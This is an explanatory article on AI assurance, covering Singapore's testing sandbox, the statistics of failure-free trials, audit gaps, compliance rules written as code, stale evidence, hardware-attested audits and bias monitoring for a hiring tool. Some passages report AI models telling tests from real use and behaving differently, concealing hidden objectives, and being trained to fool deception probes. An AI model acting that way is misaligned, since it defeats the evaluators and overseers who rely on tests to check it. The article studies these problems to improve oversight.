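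The project took four months, with about 100 hours of work by impress.ai and 120 by Asenion. Part of that time went into writing custom code, because the product had no interface for testing. impress.ai calls this a common problem with AI systems in its own account of the project, *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026).

The AI Verify Foundation case study gives no impact ratios and doesn't report whether any attack succeeded. It does report that impress.ai trained its whole organisation in AI risks and now describes the risks of certain features in its product plans. These procedural changes may well be useful, but an outsider still can't tell whether Savos scores men and women more fairly than before.

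Galvez (2026), in *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, sees the sandbox projects as part of a move towards overseeing how AI behaves in real use. The bias tests on Savos fit that description only partly, since they used invented applicants. Singapore is also trying to improve the quality of testing. A planned scheme will recognise competent testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* announces a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would make results from different testers easier to compare.

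### What 300 trials without a failure can establish

Suppose a tester runs a system 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If a system's failure rate were above 1%, it would pass 300 trials in a row less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 straight successes can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately.

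A rate of 1% still means 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but showing that takes many more trials:

| Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed without a failure | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Even a perfect score on the hospital's 100 reports would have left room for an error rate of 3%.

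Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 are enough. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester notices every failure. A tester learns much less from 300 rewordings of one question than from 300 different questions. Most testers in the pilot used a language model to judge at least some of the answers. If the judge misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 apparent successes rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

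This method also doesn't work for testing the hiring tool for bias, because no single rejection counts as a failure. A tester has to compare selection rates across many applicants.

### When real use differs from the test

A failure rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the test resembles real use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends tests that reflect real user interactions. A new product can be difficult to test this way. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) of Eightfold's AI Interviewer, language models played the job candidates, and only a candidate's name indicated race or ethnicity. The auditor warns that real interviews may differ. Real candidates also differ in their accents, schools and careers, so a tool that shows no bias in response to names could still treat real candidates unequally.

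Even a realistic test goes out of date. *Governance-as-Code* describes an advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents, which its operators rebuilt every week. After three rebuilds over six weeks, the share of answers containing invented information had risen from 3.2% to 7.1% on the same 500 questions. The language model had not changed, so a company that retested only after changing its model would have missed the increase.

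During an assessment, the company may also give the tester a more carefully configured version than its customers use, or leave out inconvenient records. In *BABL AI*, a case study on the British government's website, the auditing firm admits that companies can "modify testing results in ways we can't detect". Buying the product anonymously and testing it without warning would help, much as surprise measurements did in Gujarat. But researchers have found that some AI models can themselves distinguish tests from real use and behave differently.

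### Can behavioural tests rule out a hidden aim?

Seth and Sankarapu's 2026 position paper focuses on this problem. They compare the access an outsider would need to check the claims made under 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access outsiders usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". AI Verify does best among the seven cases they examine most closely, because an outsider can check many of its claims, such as those about bias, from outputs alone.

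They argue that governance rules increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but that outside evaluators mostly see only its outputs, which can't rule out an objective the model conceals during tests.

This is right about a model that never slips up, but a less careful one might give itself away. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model with one would reveal it in half of all test programmes. If the model passes, the chance falls to

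(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5%

Passing the tests is therefore some evidence that the model has no hidden aim. But if the model can always hide its aim, the chance that it has one stays at 10%, and the evaluator doesn't know which situation applies. A certificate that said "no hidden aims" would claim far more than the tests could support.

The claim about what the rules require is weaker. California's SB 53, for instance, mainly holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, and doesn't require them to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their comparison partly reflects their own judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 texts against the originals.

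They want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One source is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of a million answers, the probe would correctly flag at most 990 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to study more closely.

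A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe. To guard against this, Seth and Sankarapu would also have evaluators alter parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the minimum scores. Outsiders would need the kind of access that only the higher audit levels proposed for frontier developers provide. Seth and Sankarapu expect probes and simpler alterations to be feasible on models with up to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), but they don't expect the full set of checks to be feasible yet on the largest models.

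The paper also lists what would change its conclusion, including evaluators routinely detecting hidden objectives from behaviour alone before release. Until that happens, it would be sensible for regulators to accept output tests for claims about bias, but ask for more evidence when a developer claims that its model has no hidden aims.

### Compliance checks written as code

A company can also write a compliance rule as a short program that runs whenever developers change the system. For the hiring tool, the program might block any release that has no bias test for the new version.

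*Governance-as-Code* turns parts of the EU AI Act into 43 such rules and tests them on two systems that experts had also audited by hand. The rules reproduced all eight of the experts' findings for the advisory chatbot and all four for a program that writes marketing text. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the problems the rules had flagged. One rule, which compares the current document collection with the one the company assessed, detected the first rebuild.

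The Act often requires an "appropriate" level of something, which a computer can't check. The framework therefore makes the company declare a number and justify it. For robustness, meaning how well the system withstands attacks and trick questions, the minimum pass rate is

the higher of (industry minimum) and (the company's claimed rate − the drop it will tolerate)

If the industry minimum is 90% and the company claims 95% but tolerates a 3-point drop, the system has to pass at least 92% of the tests. An assessor can then challenge the minimum, the claim or the tolerated drop.

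The trial covers only two systems, and matching a manual audit doesn't reveal faults that both methods missed. A coded rule can also look more exact than it is. The chatbot's operators reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. Under one rule, this was far too few to detect a 5% change in quality with 95% confidence. But if 5% of answers were bad, a random sample of 50 would include at least one bad answer on 92% of days. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points could take a sample of about 385. Whether 50 is enough depends on whether the company needs to notice that some answers are bad or to estimate how many are.

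### Records that pass the check and are still wrong

Computers can check compliance records more easily if everyone uses the same format. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) adapted OSCAL, a NIST format for cybersecurity records, to AI systems. Each rule specifies what to measure, the limit, the reason for the limit, and whether a failure should block the system, trigger a warning or only be recorded. They tried the format on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. The first author founded the company that maintains the software.

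The credit-scoring test used a public dataset of 1,000 people and five rules. The data failed the rule on age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. It passed the rule on sex, with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. But the paper also gives rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail.

Those rates may have another problem, because they match the shares of men and women whom the dataset labels as *bad* credit risks. Comparing the shares labelled as good risks gives 64.84 / 72.32 ≈ 0.90, which passes comfortably. The records met NIST's technical specification, but it covers the format, so meeting it doesn't establish which of the three ratios is right.

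In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, Sharma and Kunkel (2026) have the AI system issue a record with every decision, and a program checks each record immediately. In 24 runs on hand-made cases, the program detected the planted faults, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Their fairness rule compares the total computing time that a scheduling system gives each of two research groups. If one group had 40 people and the other had 10, equal totals would pass, although each person in the smaller group would get four times as much. Sharma and Kunkel call the measure a simplified proxy.

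A record that was correct when a company created it can also be wrong by the time someone relies on it. Developers often reuse an old test result if none of the files listed as relevant has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, examined 38,083 changes in 714 public AI projects to see how often such lists were incomplete. For 3.3% of the changes, this rule would have kept at least one result even though code or settings behind it had changed. They inspected 40 of these cases by hand and found that 36 involved a real omission and 14 had plausibly altered the result. Test results were more likely to be out of date than the results of other steps, such as data preparation.

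In one case, in January 2024, developers at the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, changed a line in the program that measures how fair and uniform the valuations are. The program was missing from the list of relevant files, so the standard command would have kept the old measurements. Of the 264 changes before the developers corrected the list that August, 83 had a problem of this kind, compared with none of the next 141.

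Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release check that verifies digital signatures, dates and versions. It stopped eight of nine kinds of faulty or manipulated evidence but missed the ninth, a result that depended on an unlisted file. Automatically adding imported code to the lists cut the share of affected changes from 3.3% to 0.4%, with little extra testing. A company could make this improvement before buying anything more elaborate.

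### Proving which model the auditor tested

An honest test result is of little use to a customer who receives a different model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use secure hardware to address this. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material.
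2. The system calculates a digital fingerprint of the model and of the test. Changing either one would change its fingerprint.
3. It runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints to the score.
4. When a customer uses the model, a sealed area checks that the fingerprint still matches and signs each answer.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases. The uncompressed version, running on an ordinary graphics chip, answered 58.9% correctly and produced toxic text in 2.6% of cases. The secure version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 for the ordinary setup, and was about 110 times slower. The researchers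 expect newer chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Customers still have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in this trial, and a signature doesn't improve a poor test. The method also lets a company have a compressed model audited and then offer the full one as closely related, although the accuracy scores above suggest that the two can differ noticeably.

The March update would change the hiring tool's fingerprint. The company could no longer attach the signed result of 0.90 to the tool's decisions, so an employer who checked the signatures would know at once that the figure was out of date, but not that the new figure was 0.70.

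### A monitoring rule for the hiring tool

To find the 0.70, someone has to count real selections. The EU AI Act will require the provider to monitor the tool but lets it choose the measurements, so much depends on how it writes the rule. A rule that would work might look like this:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Measure | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
| Data | Every live decision by the current version, with no earlier versions mixed in |
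| Frequency | Monthly |
| Limit | 0.80 |
| If the ratio is below the limit | Warn the company and repeat the original test of 2,000 CVs on the current version |
| If the test is also below the limit | Restore the previous version and investigate |

Separating the versions is essential. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply each month, and the company instead calculates the ratio for the latest 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Two months after the update, 600 of those women would have applied through the old version and 400 through the new one. Their combined selection rate would be 41%, and the ratio would be 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82, so the company would see no reason to act.

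In the first month after the update, the tool would select about 100 men and 70 women, a ratio of 0.70 when the versions are counted separately. Monthly figures vary by chance, but the ratio would fall below 0.80 in the first month about 87% of the time, and at least once in the first two months about 98% of the time.

The same unevenness would cause false alarms. If the true ratio were still 0.90, the monthly figure would drop below 0.80 about 13% of the time, or once or twice a year. The company should therefore respond to a low figure by first repeating the original test, not by automatically shutting the system down. The test is large enough to distinguish 0.90 from 0.70 reliably, and repeating it would take an afternoon. If the result is close to 0.70, the update almost certainly caused the drop. If it is still 0.90, the company should check whether the mix of applicants has changed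 and whether next month's figure is also low.
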